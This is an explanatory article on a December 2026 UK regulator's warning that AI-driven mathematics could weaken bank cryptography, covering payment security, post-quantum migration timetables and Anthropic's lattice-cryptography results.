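# The UK Warning to Banks about AI and Encryption, December 2026

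## How banks depend on cryptography

On 1 December 2026 Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that banks and insurers should have contingency plans in case advances in artificial intelligence weaken their cryptography. The day before, the AI company Anthropic had published four papers with AI-produced results on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards. Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026) noted the day after the hearing that the papers did not break the encryption that protects payments today.

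Cryptography is a set of mathematical methods for protecting data. Banks use one of these, encryption, to keep data secret, so that a stranger on the same café wi-fi cannot read a customer's balance. They also need authentication, meaning proof of identity, so that the customer knows the app has reached the real bank and the bank knows it is dealing with the real customer. Finally, they need integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed a message on its way, because changing a £100 payment to £100,000 does harm even if nobody has read the message.

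A bank must also be able to show a third party, such as a court, that a particular customer signed a particular contract, according to *Quantum-readiness for the financial system* (Auer, Dodson and colleagues, 2025). The paper was published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks.

### Shared keys and key pairs

The cryptographic methods are public. Their protection comes from a key, a long number that an attacker does not have and cannot feasibly guess.

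In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same key to scramble and unscramble data. The usual method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is fast, and banks use it for nearly all bulk data. But both sides need the key before they start, and a bank with ten million customers cannot hand each of them a secret key in person.

Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. Each party has a public key, which anyone may know, and a matching private key, which its owner keeps secret. It is too slow for bulk data, so banks use it instead to agree on a symmetric key and to create digital signatures.

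Small numbers can show how the Diffie–Hellman method of key agreement works. A customer's phone and the bank's server openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The phone picks a secret number, 3, divides 5³ = 125 by 23, and sends the remainder, 10. The server picks a different secret number, 4, divides 5⁴ = 625 by 23, and sends the remainder, 4. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its secret number and divides by 23 again. The phone calculates 4³ = 64 and the server calculates 10⁴ = 10,000. Both get a remainder of 18, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 4, and must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10. That takes seconds with numbers this small, but nobody has published a way to do it in a useful time on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same thing with points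 on a curve instead of remainders, and is as strong with much shorter keys.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the public key can check. RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the classic example. In a small version, a bank multiplies two prime numbers, 5 and 11, to get 55. It publishes 55 and the number 3 as its public key, and keeps the number 7 private. To sign the message "2", the bank computes 2⁷ = 128 and divides by 55, and the remainder, 18, is the signature. Anyone can check the signature by computing 18³ = 5,832 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. If someone alters the message in transit, the check fails. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the private 7 and sign as the bank. Real RSA keys commonly use a product of more than 600 digits, and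 the signer signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, rather than the message itself.

A phone checks that a public key belongs to the bank by using a certificate, a statement that matches the key to a name and is signed by an organisation the phone's maker already trusts. Each signature is backed by another, in a chain that ends at what engineers call a root of trust. Anyone who could forge a root's signature could certify any key under any name, including the bank's.

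### One payment, from login to settlement

Suppose a customer uses a banking app to send a £40,000 house deposit by CHAPS, the UK's system for high-value payments. (Most everyday app payments go through Faster Payments, where banks settle the net sums between them later.) Details vary by bank, but the payment uses cryptography roughly as follows.

1. **The app itself.** Before installing the app or an update, the phone checks a digital signature on the software, so that the customer runs the code that the bank released and not a doctored copy.
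2. **The connection.** The app contacts the bank's server using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also secures websites. The server presents its certificate. Phone and server carry out an elliptic-curve key agreement, and the server signs the exchange, which assures the phone that it has agreed a key with the bank and not with someone in between. From here on AES encrypts everything.
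3. **The login.** The customer now has to prove who they are. A password does this by secrecy alone. In many apps a fingerprint or face unlocks a private key inside the phone, and the phone uses that key to sign a random number from the bank.
4. **The instruction.** The payee's details and the amount travel under the AES key together with an authentication code, a short check value that depends on both the key and the message. If a single digit changes, the code no longer matches.
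5. **Bank to central bank.** The customer's bank writes a payment message and sends it through a secure gateway. BIS's *Project Leap* (2025), an account of experiments on a European payment system, describes the usual arrangement for such systems: public-key methods identify the participants and set up the keys, and AES encrypts the traffic. A digital signature ties each message to the bank that sent it, while hashes and authentication codes expose any tampering.
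6. **Settlement.** The Bank of England takes £40,000 from the sending bank's account at the central bank and adds it to the receiving bank's. At that point the payment is final. The receiving bank then credits the seller's solicitor.

Chip card payments use public-key methods to check that the card is genuine when the terminal is offline, and symmetric methods when the terminal asks the bank for approval.

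If the key agreement in step 2 or step 5 stopped being secure, an attacker who had recorded the traffic could work out the AES key without breaking AES itself. They could then read the session, including balances, payees and perhaps the password. An attacker who could do this within seconds, while the session was still open, could also alter messages. Slower attacks would still be harmful because financial records stay sensitive for decades. Attackers can store encrypted traffic today in the hope of reading it once a method exists, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

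If signatures failed, an attacker could impersonate a bank by running a fake server to collect logins or by passing off a malicious update as the bank's own software. An attacker could also send the settlement system a forged instruction in a bank's name, and because settlement is final, the victim could not simply cancel it. Forging one signature would probably not be enough to steal a large sum, since banks also have payment limits, fraud checks and daily reconciliation. But those controls were designed to catch occasional fraud, on the assumption that signatures keep out nearly all forgeries.

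Attackers can decrypt old data retroactively, but as Auer and colleagues point out, they must be able to forge a signature while it still counts for something. That period can still be long, as with a 25-year mortgage or a device that will accept signed updates for its whole working life.

Systems like CHAPS settle many times their country's annual GDP each year. BIS cites a Hudson Institute estimate that an attack with a quantum computer on Fedwire, the American counterpart of CHAPS, could cut US real GDP by 10 to 17 per cent. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how long the system would be down and how the Federal Reserve would respond, so it should not carry much weight. The same source makes a more modest point that is more persuasive and closer to a bank supervisor's concerns. Even a short period of doubt about the safeguards might make firms pull their money out of markets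 that looked exposed, whether or not anyone had forged anything.

### Hard problems that nobody has proved hard

The public-key cryptography in the payment above depends on what cryptographers call hardness assumptions, which are unproven beliefs that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. RSA is secure if it is hard to split a huge number into its prime factors. Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves are secure if it is hard to recover the secret power, or its equivalent on the curve. The evidence for these assumptions is that capable people have looked for fast methods for decades and have not published one.

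That is decent evidence, but it reflects how people have searched as well as how hard the problem is. If the search suddenly gets faster or goes somewhere new, past failures count for less. AI is relevant because it could change the search in either way. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, opens by saying that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to".

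In 1994 Peter Shor published a fast method for factoring big numbers, but it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have. Quantum computers exploit quantum mechanics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary hardware. The powers in the examples above leave remainders that repeat in a cycle, and the length of the cycle can be used to work out the secret. Quantum computers would be unusually good at finding such cycles. The same idea defeats elliptic curves, so a single machine would break both of the families that banks rely on. BIS quotes a 2025 estimate by the researcher Craig Gidney that fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could do in under a week what would take an ordinary computer millennia. According to *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026), the working assumption has been that such machines may arrive in five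 to ten years.

Quantum computers would do less damage to symmetric encryption. The best general quantum method for guessing keys would reduce a search of 2¹²⁸ possibilities to about 2⁶⁴ steps, which is a serious loss of security, but doubling the key length to 256 bits would bring the search back to about 2¹²⁸ steps. Banks can already use AES with 256-bit keys.

A fast method that ran on ordinary computers would be a more immediate threat, because attackers would not have to wait for new hardware. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, said with some understatement in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that an efficient method against RSA or elliptic curves would be "fairly serious".

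### Post-quantum cryptography and lattices

Post-quantum cryptography is public-key cryptography that runs on today's phones and servers but is based on problems that seem hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked researchers for candidates in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. The most relevant here are ML-KEM, for key agreement, and ML-DSA, for signatures. With ML-KEM, one side generates a secret and sends it in a form that only the other side's private key can open. In the house-deposit payment, ML-KEM would replace the elliptic-curve exchange in step 2, and ML-DSA could provide the signatures.

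Both use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the crossings on graph paper, but cryptographers work in hundreds of dimensions. The problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given spot slightly off the grid. This is easy to do by eye on graph paper, but no one knows an efficient way to do it in hundreds of dimensions when the grid is described awkwardly.

The same problem can be described with school algebra. A pupil can solve for several unknowns given enough equations. But if a small random error is added to the answer of every equation, the ordinary method magnifies the errors with each step until the result is useless. The unknowns are the private key, and the equations with errors are the public key.

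Lattices come in structured and unstructured kinds. In an unstructured lattice, a block of 256 by 256 coefficients contains 65,536 unrelated numbers. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA each such block follows an algebraic pattern, so a computer can rebuild all of it from one row of 256. The savings are considerable. A mid-strength ML-KEM public key takes up 1,184 bytes, against 15,632 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured design aimed at the same level of security. (An elliptic-curve key needs about 32, which is one reason why nobody can simply drop the new methods into old systems.)

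Structure that helps the designer of a lattice may also help an attacker. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical known attacks ignore this structure, and so treat a structured lattice as no easier to break than an unstructured one. Anthropic's papers bear on whether that assumption is right, but Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that the NCSC sees no real threat in them to ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

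Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, already support ML-KEM, and that Signal and iMessage use it in their messaging protocols. ML-DSA is further behind, with some early use in signing software and certificates. It makes sense for ML-KEM to come first, because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a capable quantum computer, but they need that computer before they can forge signatures. The NCSC's timetable has UK organisations completing the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2035.

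### Software flaws and mathematical advances

News reports tend to use "encryption flaw" for two very different kinds of problem that require different responses.

A programmer can implement a sound cryptographic method badly. The standard example is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the widely used OpenSSL library. A missing length check let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including private keys. The developers released a patch on the day the bug became public. Operators had to install it and replace keys that might have leaked, but they kept using the same methods because the mathematics was sound.

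A mathematical advance that weakens a cryptographic method affects every protocol and piece of software that uses it, even software with no bugs to patch. Sometimes longer keys are enough, as with AES. If they are not, everyone needs a different method. A bank cannot make that change alone, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, whether the other end is a customer's old phone, a card terminal or the central bank. Replacing the method also does not protect traffic that somebody has already recorded.

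Cryptographers often learn of a theoretical weakness well before anyone has a working attack. Researchers announced one in SHA-1, then a standard hash function, in 2005. They first publicly demonstrated two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint in 2017, when some systems still depended on the function. It is unclear whether AI-produced mathematics will leave as much time between a first theoretical result and a working attack, and a contingency plan is mostly meant for cases where that time is short.

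### Who does what in the UK

Four public bodies come up repeatedly in this story, and the press mixes some of them up.

- **The PRA** supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers: whether they can stay solvent and keep operating. It is part of the Bank of England. Braddick accordingly has two jobs, and the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Katharine Braddick as Deputy Governor for Prudential Regulation* (2026), the record of her appointment hearing in April, covers both: Deputy Governor of the Bank and chief executive of the PRA.
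- **The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)** is a separate regulator. It deals with how firms treat their customers and with the fairness of markets.
- **The Bank of England**, apart from the PRA, runs CHAPS and holds the accounts in which banks settle with each other. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the system as a whole and sets out its view in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).
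- **The NCSC**, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the government's technical authority on cyber security. It judges what a cryptographic result means and recommends what to do. It does not regulate banks.

The "financial watchdog" in the December headlines was the PRA, not the FCA. The two are easy to confuse. In October 2026, *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (Norman, 2026) used "banking watchdog" for the PRA, while *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (Hodge, 2026) called the FCA "the UK's financial regulator". The FCA had also just given a warning about AI, but it concerned weaknesses in firms' cyber defences and controls that could not keep up, whereas Braddick's warning concerned the cryptography itself.

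## Plans to replace bank encryption before the AI findings

The threat from quantum computers had already given UK banks a reason to replace their public-key cryptography when Braddick spoke to MPs. Governments wanted to start the replacement, which engineers call migration, before anyone built a quantum computer large enough to break this cryptography.

### The dates

Nobody could plan in much detail until replacement standards existed, so the timetable begins in August 2024, when NIST published ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, its first post-quantum standards. SLH-DSA is a signature method that relies on hash functions instead of the lattices used by the other two. Its signatures are large and slow to make, but it would still be secure if lattices turned out to be weak. The 2024 standards included no equivalent fallback for key agreement.

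The NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, published in March 2025, gives the UK's dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography. By 2028 an organisation should know which of its cryptographic services need upgrading and have a plan. It should make the high-priority upgrades by 2031 and finish the rest by 2035. The NCSC expects most small businesses to get the new methods through ordinary software updates, while some larger organisations will have to plan and spend heavily. The dates were still in place on 2 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*.

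The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which UK financial firms and the Bank of England work together, published guidance specifically for finance in April 2025. By that October, there was enough advice that the GFMA, a trade association for global banks, had convened roundtables to map who was issuing it (GFMA, 2025).

In January 2026, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026), which the Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair, published the nearest thing to an international timetable for banks. It suggested 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems and 2035 for the sector as a whole. These dates are not binding, since the group wrote that its statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations".

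Two months later Google set itself a target of 2029. In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, it cited better quantum hardware, better error correction, and lower estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to factor large numbers. Google builds quantum computers, so it is well informed but also has an interest in making them sound close. However, it was committing its own engineers to the work, which is some evidence that it was sincere. The target matters to banks because many of their customers use Google's browser and phones, and Google said that Android 17 would include ML-DSA.

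The US government followed in June with the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, kept 2035 as the date for agencies' remaining systems, so reports that the order ended the old 2035 target were only partly right. The Hacker News (2026) traced that target to a 2022 presidential memorandum. National security systems have a separate timetable.

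The order starts work on a rule that would require federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. It does not bind private banks, including British ones, but banks buy servers and cloud services from many of those contractors.

| Who set the date | When | Priority systems | Everything else | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | March 2025 | 2031 | 2035 | UK organisations, as guidance |
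| G7 Cyber Expert Group | January 2026 | 2030–32 | 2035 | Financial firms, as a suggestion |
| Google | March 2026 | 2029 | 2029 | Google |
| The White House and Vought | June 2026 | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | 2035 | US federal agencies |

On 3 September 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* (2026). This group consists of national cyber agencies and is separate from the financial one. It warned that "several recent advances" pointed to an earlier arrival of quantum computers able to break public-key cryptography, and urged organisations to begin migrating as soon as possible. *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the advice was for every sector, not only critical infrastructure.

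### Harvest now, decrypt later

The main reason to replace bank encryption before a quantum computer can break it is that an attacker can copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once someone can break the key agreement. The bank would probably notice neither the copying nor the decryption, and an upgrade in 2031 would not protect traffic copied in 2026.

This matters more the longer the contents stay sensitive. A one-time login code is worthless after a few minutes, but a scan of a passport or a customer's medical details in an insurance claim could do harm for decades. The G7 Central Bank Quantum Technologies Working Group's *Preparing for Quantum Technologies* (2026) adds less obvious cases, including banks' communications with central banks and the data they send to supervisors.

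Nobody outside the intelligence community can say how much of this collecting goes on, because copying leaves little trace and a state that did it would have no reason to announce it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security still described it as an immediate risk when presenting the September publication. That seems fair, since the exposure begins when the data is sent, before the quantum computer arrives.

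### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the problem into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. Some data is exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a bank has records that must stay secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and expects the old encryption to hold for 12. Records the bank sends under the old encryption at the end of year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who kept copies could read them from year 12, five years before that.

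The 5-year shortfall is the worst case, and applies to records sent just before the migration finishes in year 7. A record sent today loses its sensitivity in year 10, two years before anyone can break its encryption. Records sent after year 2 would still be sensitive at that point, and the later they are sent, the longer they would be exposed. To avoid any exposure, the bank would have to migrate in 2 years instead of 7.

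The bank can estimate the first two numbers reasonably well, but it mostly has to guess the third. The table keeps *x* at 10 and *y* at 7.

| Years until someone can break the encryption | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 years to spare |
| 17 | No shortfall and nothing to spare |
| 12 | 5-year shortfall |
| 8 | 9-year shortfall |
| 5 | 12-year shortfall, with the migration still 2 years from finished |

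Using the average date understates the expected shortfall. If 8, 12 and 20 years are equally likely, their average is 13⅓ years, which gives a shortfall of 3⅔ years. But the shortfalls in the three cases are 9, 5 and 0 years, which average 4⅔, because the spare years in the third case do not make up for the records exposed in the first two. Uncertainty about the date is therefore, if anything, a reason to start sooner.

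The last row of the table covers a different kind of risk. If the encryption fails before the migration is over, attackers can forge signatures that the bank still accepts, as well as read old recordings. For most signatures, it is enough to compare the length of the migration (*y*) with the time until the encryption fails (*z*). A bank that needs 7 years to migrate has 5 years to spare if the encryption fails in 12 years, but finishes 2 years late if it fails in 5.

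This probably explains a change in Google's priorities. The usual advice, which the White House followed, is to replace key agreement before signatures. Google wrote in March that it was giving priority to authentication. Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, inferred that Google was worried about a break as early as 2030. Cloudflare also reported that the technology chief of IBM's quantum-safe business could not rule out attacks on high-value targets in 2029. The G7 central banks were more cautious. They described a "non-negligible probability" over the coming decade and stressed that estimates vary widely.

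All these estimates of *z* are about quantum computers. But the inequality applies whatever breaks the encryption, so a new mathematical method that ran on ordinary computers would also shorten *z*. Outsiders can see at least some of the progress in quantum hardware, but a mathematical discovery may come without warning.

### Why a bank needs years

The seven-year timeline is long because cryptography is in nearly everything a bank runs, often in places where nobody has looked for years.

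A bank must first find the encryption it needs to replace. In a separate guide for technical managers, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that many organisations cannot see where or how their systems use cryptography. It can be in routers, email servers, databases, cloud services and the connections between them. For each use, the bank needs to know the method, the key length and what the key is for. Automated tools can scan networks and source code, but they will miss some uses, and the bank's systems keep changing during the search. The group therefore recommends repeating the search periodically. Otherwise, a forgotten link to an old supplier could still be using RSA after the bank believes it has finished.

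The bank must next deal with its hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant machines that hold its most valuable private keys. A payment system sends a message to the module, which signs it and returns the signature without releasing the key. Vought tells US agencies that such equipment must be able to handle old and new kinds of key side by side. Some modules can do so after an update, and others will have to be replaced. The bank must then create new keys under strict controls and get new certificates for them. It may also have to wait for a laboratory to validate the module. The White House ordered NIST to speed up its validation programme, which suggests that this wait was an obstacle.

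Much of the work depends on banks' suppliers. A bank typically buys its core software, cloud computing and card processing from other firms, and cannot upgrade them until those firms do. CMS's *Quantum Computing in Financial Services* notes that CMORG's guidance covers this dependence. The G7 Cyber Expert Group adds that firms can struggle to get detailed plans from their suppliers. Smaller banks are the most exposed because they buy more from suppliers and have less leverage over them.

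Some devices are also hard for a bank to reach. A payment card stays in a customer's wallet for several years, and a cash machine may stay in place for ten or more. The chip on a card has little memory and has to respond while a customer waits at a till. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. The bank therefore has to wait for suitable chips and then for the old cards to expire. If a device checks software updates against a built-in public key, an engineer may have to visit it to replace that key.

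Finally, the bank has to coordinate each change with whoever is at the other end of the connection. In practice the two sides add the new method, run it alongside the old one, and switch the old one off when everybody is ready. Only the last step protects against forgery, because an attacker who can forge old signatures can use them for as long as a receiver accepts them. One slow participant can therefore delay that protection for all the others.

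Encryption has been slow to replace in the past. AES became a US standard in 2001 as the replacement for an older cipher called DES, but according to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, NIST did not disallow the last form of DES until January 2024. Both ciphers are symmetric, which is the easier kind of encryption to replace.

### How far firms had got

There is little evidence on progress. In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group wrote that "some participants" in finance had begun to develop migration plans and adopt the new methods. It said many organisations had started pilots, for example by adding post-quantum key agreement to their web servers, but gave no number for either group. A pilot on a public website is also one of the easier steps, because browser makers have already added support for post-quantum key agreement.

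The WFE, which represents stock exchanges and clearing houses, said its members were following the regulations, talking to suppliers and "starting to assess" their cryptography. This work is the first phase of the NCSC's timetable, due by 2028. Europol's *Prioritising Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration Activities in Financial Services* said financial organisations now had to move from designing a strategy to carrying it out.

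None of these statements shows what share of banks was ready. Measuring that would require asking every firm the same questions, as Switzerland's financial regulator has done. The G7 Cyber Expert Group listed a system-wide assessment of readiness among the steps authorities might take, so it evidently considered the question open.

### The case for waiting

The NCSC has made some decent arguments for taking the migration slowly. In slides for a 2024 cryptography meeting, it warned that "rushing migration will lead to bad cyber security outcomes" and advised organisations to set their pace by the availability of well-implemented products and to fit the work into regular upgrades. New code has new bugs, so a bank that hurries may replace a distant quantum risk with a software flaw that someone can exploit soon.

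The mathematics is also newer. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's competition, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE did not use lattices, so its failure reveals little about ML-KEM's security, but it shows that experts can miss a fatal weakness even after years of scrutiny. A bank that had adopted SIKE early would have had to migrate twice.

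Cost is the other objection. The bank pays for new hardware, testing, training and scarce specialists, and it takes those specialists away from other problems. The WFE mentions AI-related threats and wider demands for cyber resilience among the competing pressures on exchanges. If quantum computers are 20 years away, the bank in the example above could start 3 years later with no loss of secrecy, and would find cheaper and better-tested products by then.

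According to eSecurity Planet's *G7 Urges Organizations to Start Post-Quantum Migration Now* (2026), the G7 replies that uncertainty about the date is no reason to delay preparing. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guide also argues that an early, controlled migration costs less, since a bank can replace much of its equipment on its normal schedule. A bank that waits until the danger is obvious will have to do everything at once while competing with every other bank for the same engineers, so on this view the warning against rushing is a reason to start early.

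That reply is convincing for the inventory, which is useful whatever goes wrong and does not commit a bank to any particular method. It is also fairly convincing for key agreement, because a bank cannot take back recorded traffic and a hybrid scheme can keep the old protection alongside the new. It is weaker for payment cards and cash machines, where a bank may do better to wait for mature products, as long as it knows which devices it is waiting to replace.

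## What AI systems had found about cryptography by 30 November 2026

The migration plans were based on the assumptions that the threat to today's public-key cryptography was a quantum computer and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were safe replacements. In 2026, AI systems began to produce mathematics relevant to both assumptions.

By 30 November 2026, AI was solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results in one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard for computers to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote the next day that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that proof for as long as he had known her. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the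 company's Claude model. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) lists that proof among the reasons people found the later rumours believable. These results made it natural to ask whether AI would also solve the problems behind public-key cryptography.

AI had also found attacks on cryptographic algorithms themselves. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 28 July, reported two. One greatly reduced the work of breaking HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. The other worked on a version of AES with a 128-bit key, cut down from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The AES attack needs an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026), and nobody had to change any software in use.

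AI systems had found less about RSA. An Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number by organising computing power rather than using a new method. Google DeepMind researchers reported that AI agents under human supervision had found two weaknesses in systems with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are half the length of the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

### Two weeks of rumours

On 16 November Anthropic shared drafts of new results with outside cryptographers and the US government. Cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT at about the same time. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), dates the meeting to 17 November. The AI commentator Andrew Curran noticed that the online programme had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, and that someone had since shortened the session's title to "discussion".

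The public rumours began with Aaronson. In a blog post on 25 November, mostly about other mathematics, he wrote that he was "virtually certain" that AI labs had one or more "bombshells" relevant to code-breaking. Two days later he wrote that a lab would soon publish a major theoretical result that posed no imminent threat to any existing system. He added that he had heard countless rumours about other findings, some of which would be an imminent threat if true.

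The second part spread much faster than the first. By that Friday somebody had posted that an AI company had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. The Guardian reported on Saturday that labs might be holding findings that could cause global chaos, and Elon Musk wrote that he had heard the RSA story from a few people. On Monday 30 November Germany's federal cyber security agency confirmed that its experts were examining the claim. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) presented this as a warning that RSA "may have been cracked", although examining the claim did not mean the agency believed it.

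Nobody had published any evidence for the story. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase wrote on 28 November that it had seen nothing specific to suggest an immediate practical threat. Otto (2026) reported this the next day in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*.

Otto focused mainly on a new website for the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. The site linked to a statement marked "Forthcoming", which did not reassure people. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee who had drawn attention to the site, had to post again to explain that the group was independent of the company. CIRG's members come mostly from universities and serve in a personal capacity.

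The title of the main paper became public before the paper did. Charles Hoskinson, who knew of the result in advance, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash, according to Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026).

### Anthropic's four papers

Anthropic published four papers late on 30 November and credited the results to unreleased Claude models. It also published the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

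The main paper, which is 283 pages long, proves that a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems, of the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on, in "quasi-polynomial" time. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, *n*, for example as $n^3$. Cryptographers want an attacker's running time to grow exponentially, for example as $2^n$. Quasi-polynomial growth, such as $n^{\log_2 n}$, falls between the two and is much closer to polynomial.

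| *n* | Polynomial, $n^3$ | Quasi-polynomial, $n^{\log_2 n}$ | Exponential, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

Cryptographers had expected these lattice problems to behave roughly as in the last column, even for a quantum computer. According to Ryan, the paper shows that extremely large structured lattices of one kind are easier to break than unstructured lattices of similar size.

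Aaronson concluded that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". When NIST chose its lattice schemes in 2022, he had asked people why they did not accept larger keys in exchange for a problem with less structure, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His conclusion is fair as a statement about theory, but a bank's security team could easily read too much into it, because nothing in the four papers breaks ML-KEM or ML-DSA as used in practice.

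At the sizes in use, the new method is far slower than previously known attacks, which are themselves impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, describes the scale of the attack as "galactic", a word computer scientists use for methods that are fast in theory but useless in practice. Steven Galbraith, a mathematician at the University of Auckland, compared such a method to a recipe that needs more eggs than all the world's chickens can lay (Ilanko, *AI company finds weakness in future cybersecurity*, 2026).

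CIRG used AI models to help reduce the number of operations the attack needs and to estimate how many would remain. Attacking even the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would still take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, on assumptions that favour the attacker. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would still be far larger if each of those atoms contained a universe of its own. In 2022, by contrast, Ward Beullens found a practical attack on Rainbow, a finalist in NIST's competition. It broke the lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop (*Beyond LWE*, 2026).

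The attack also needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or unstructured. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method, and Aaronson gives this pairing as one reason there is no imminent danger. This holds for now because an attacker with ordinary computers would have to break both methods. The pairing would add little protection against a quantum computer big enough for Anthropic's attack, because that machine could also break the older method.

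Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and the other three papers strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG considers these results "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems can resist quantum computers. The value of the theorems does not depend on how Anthropic found them, but a failed search for attacks is stronger evidence if more effort went into it. Galbraith pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed how long the project took or what the computing cost. CIRG has asked AI labs to publish such information, including what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

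Some members of CIRG have a personal stake in lattice cryptography. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group nevertheless predicted that somebody would soon improve the attack, and it urged NIST to standardise more methods based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they were less efficient. It advised users to carry on with the migration.

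Anthropic's position was similar. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run but still ranked them among "the strongest public key algorithms available".

### Growth and actual cost

Anthropic's main theorem is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the computation needed grows as the problem gets larger without limit. Such a result can be correct and important without affecting problems of any size used in practice.

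An invented example shows why. Suppose the old method of breaking some cipher takes $2^{n/10}$ steps and somebody discovers a new one that takes $2^{500} \times n^3$. The number of steps grows exponentially with $n$ in the old method and only polynomially in the new one, so a theorist would rightly call the discovery an enormous advance. But the new method takes at least $2^{500}$ steps, however small $n$ is.

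| *n* | Old method | New method | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁶ | 2⁵²⁴ | Old |
| 5,000 | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 2⁵³⁷ | Old |
| 6,000 | 2⁶⁰⁰ | 2⁵³⁸ | New |
| 10,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁵⁴⁰ | New |

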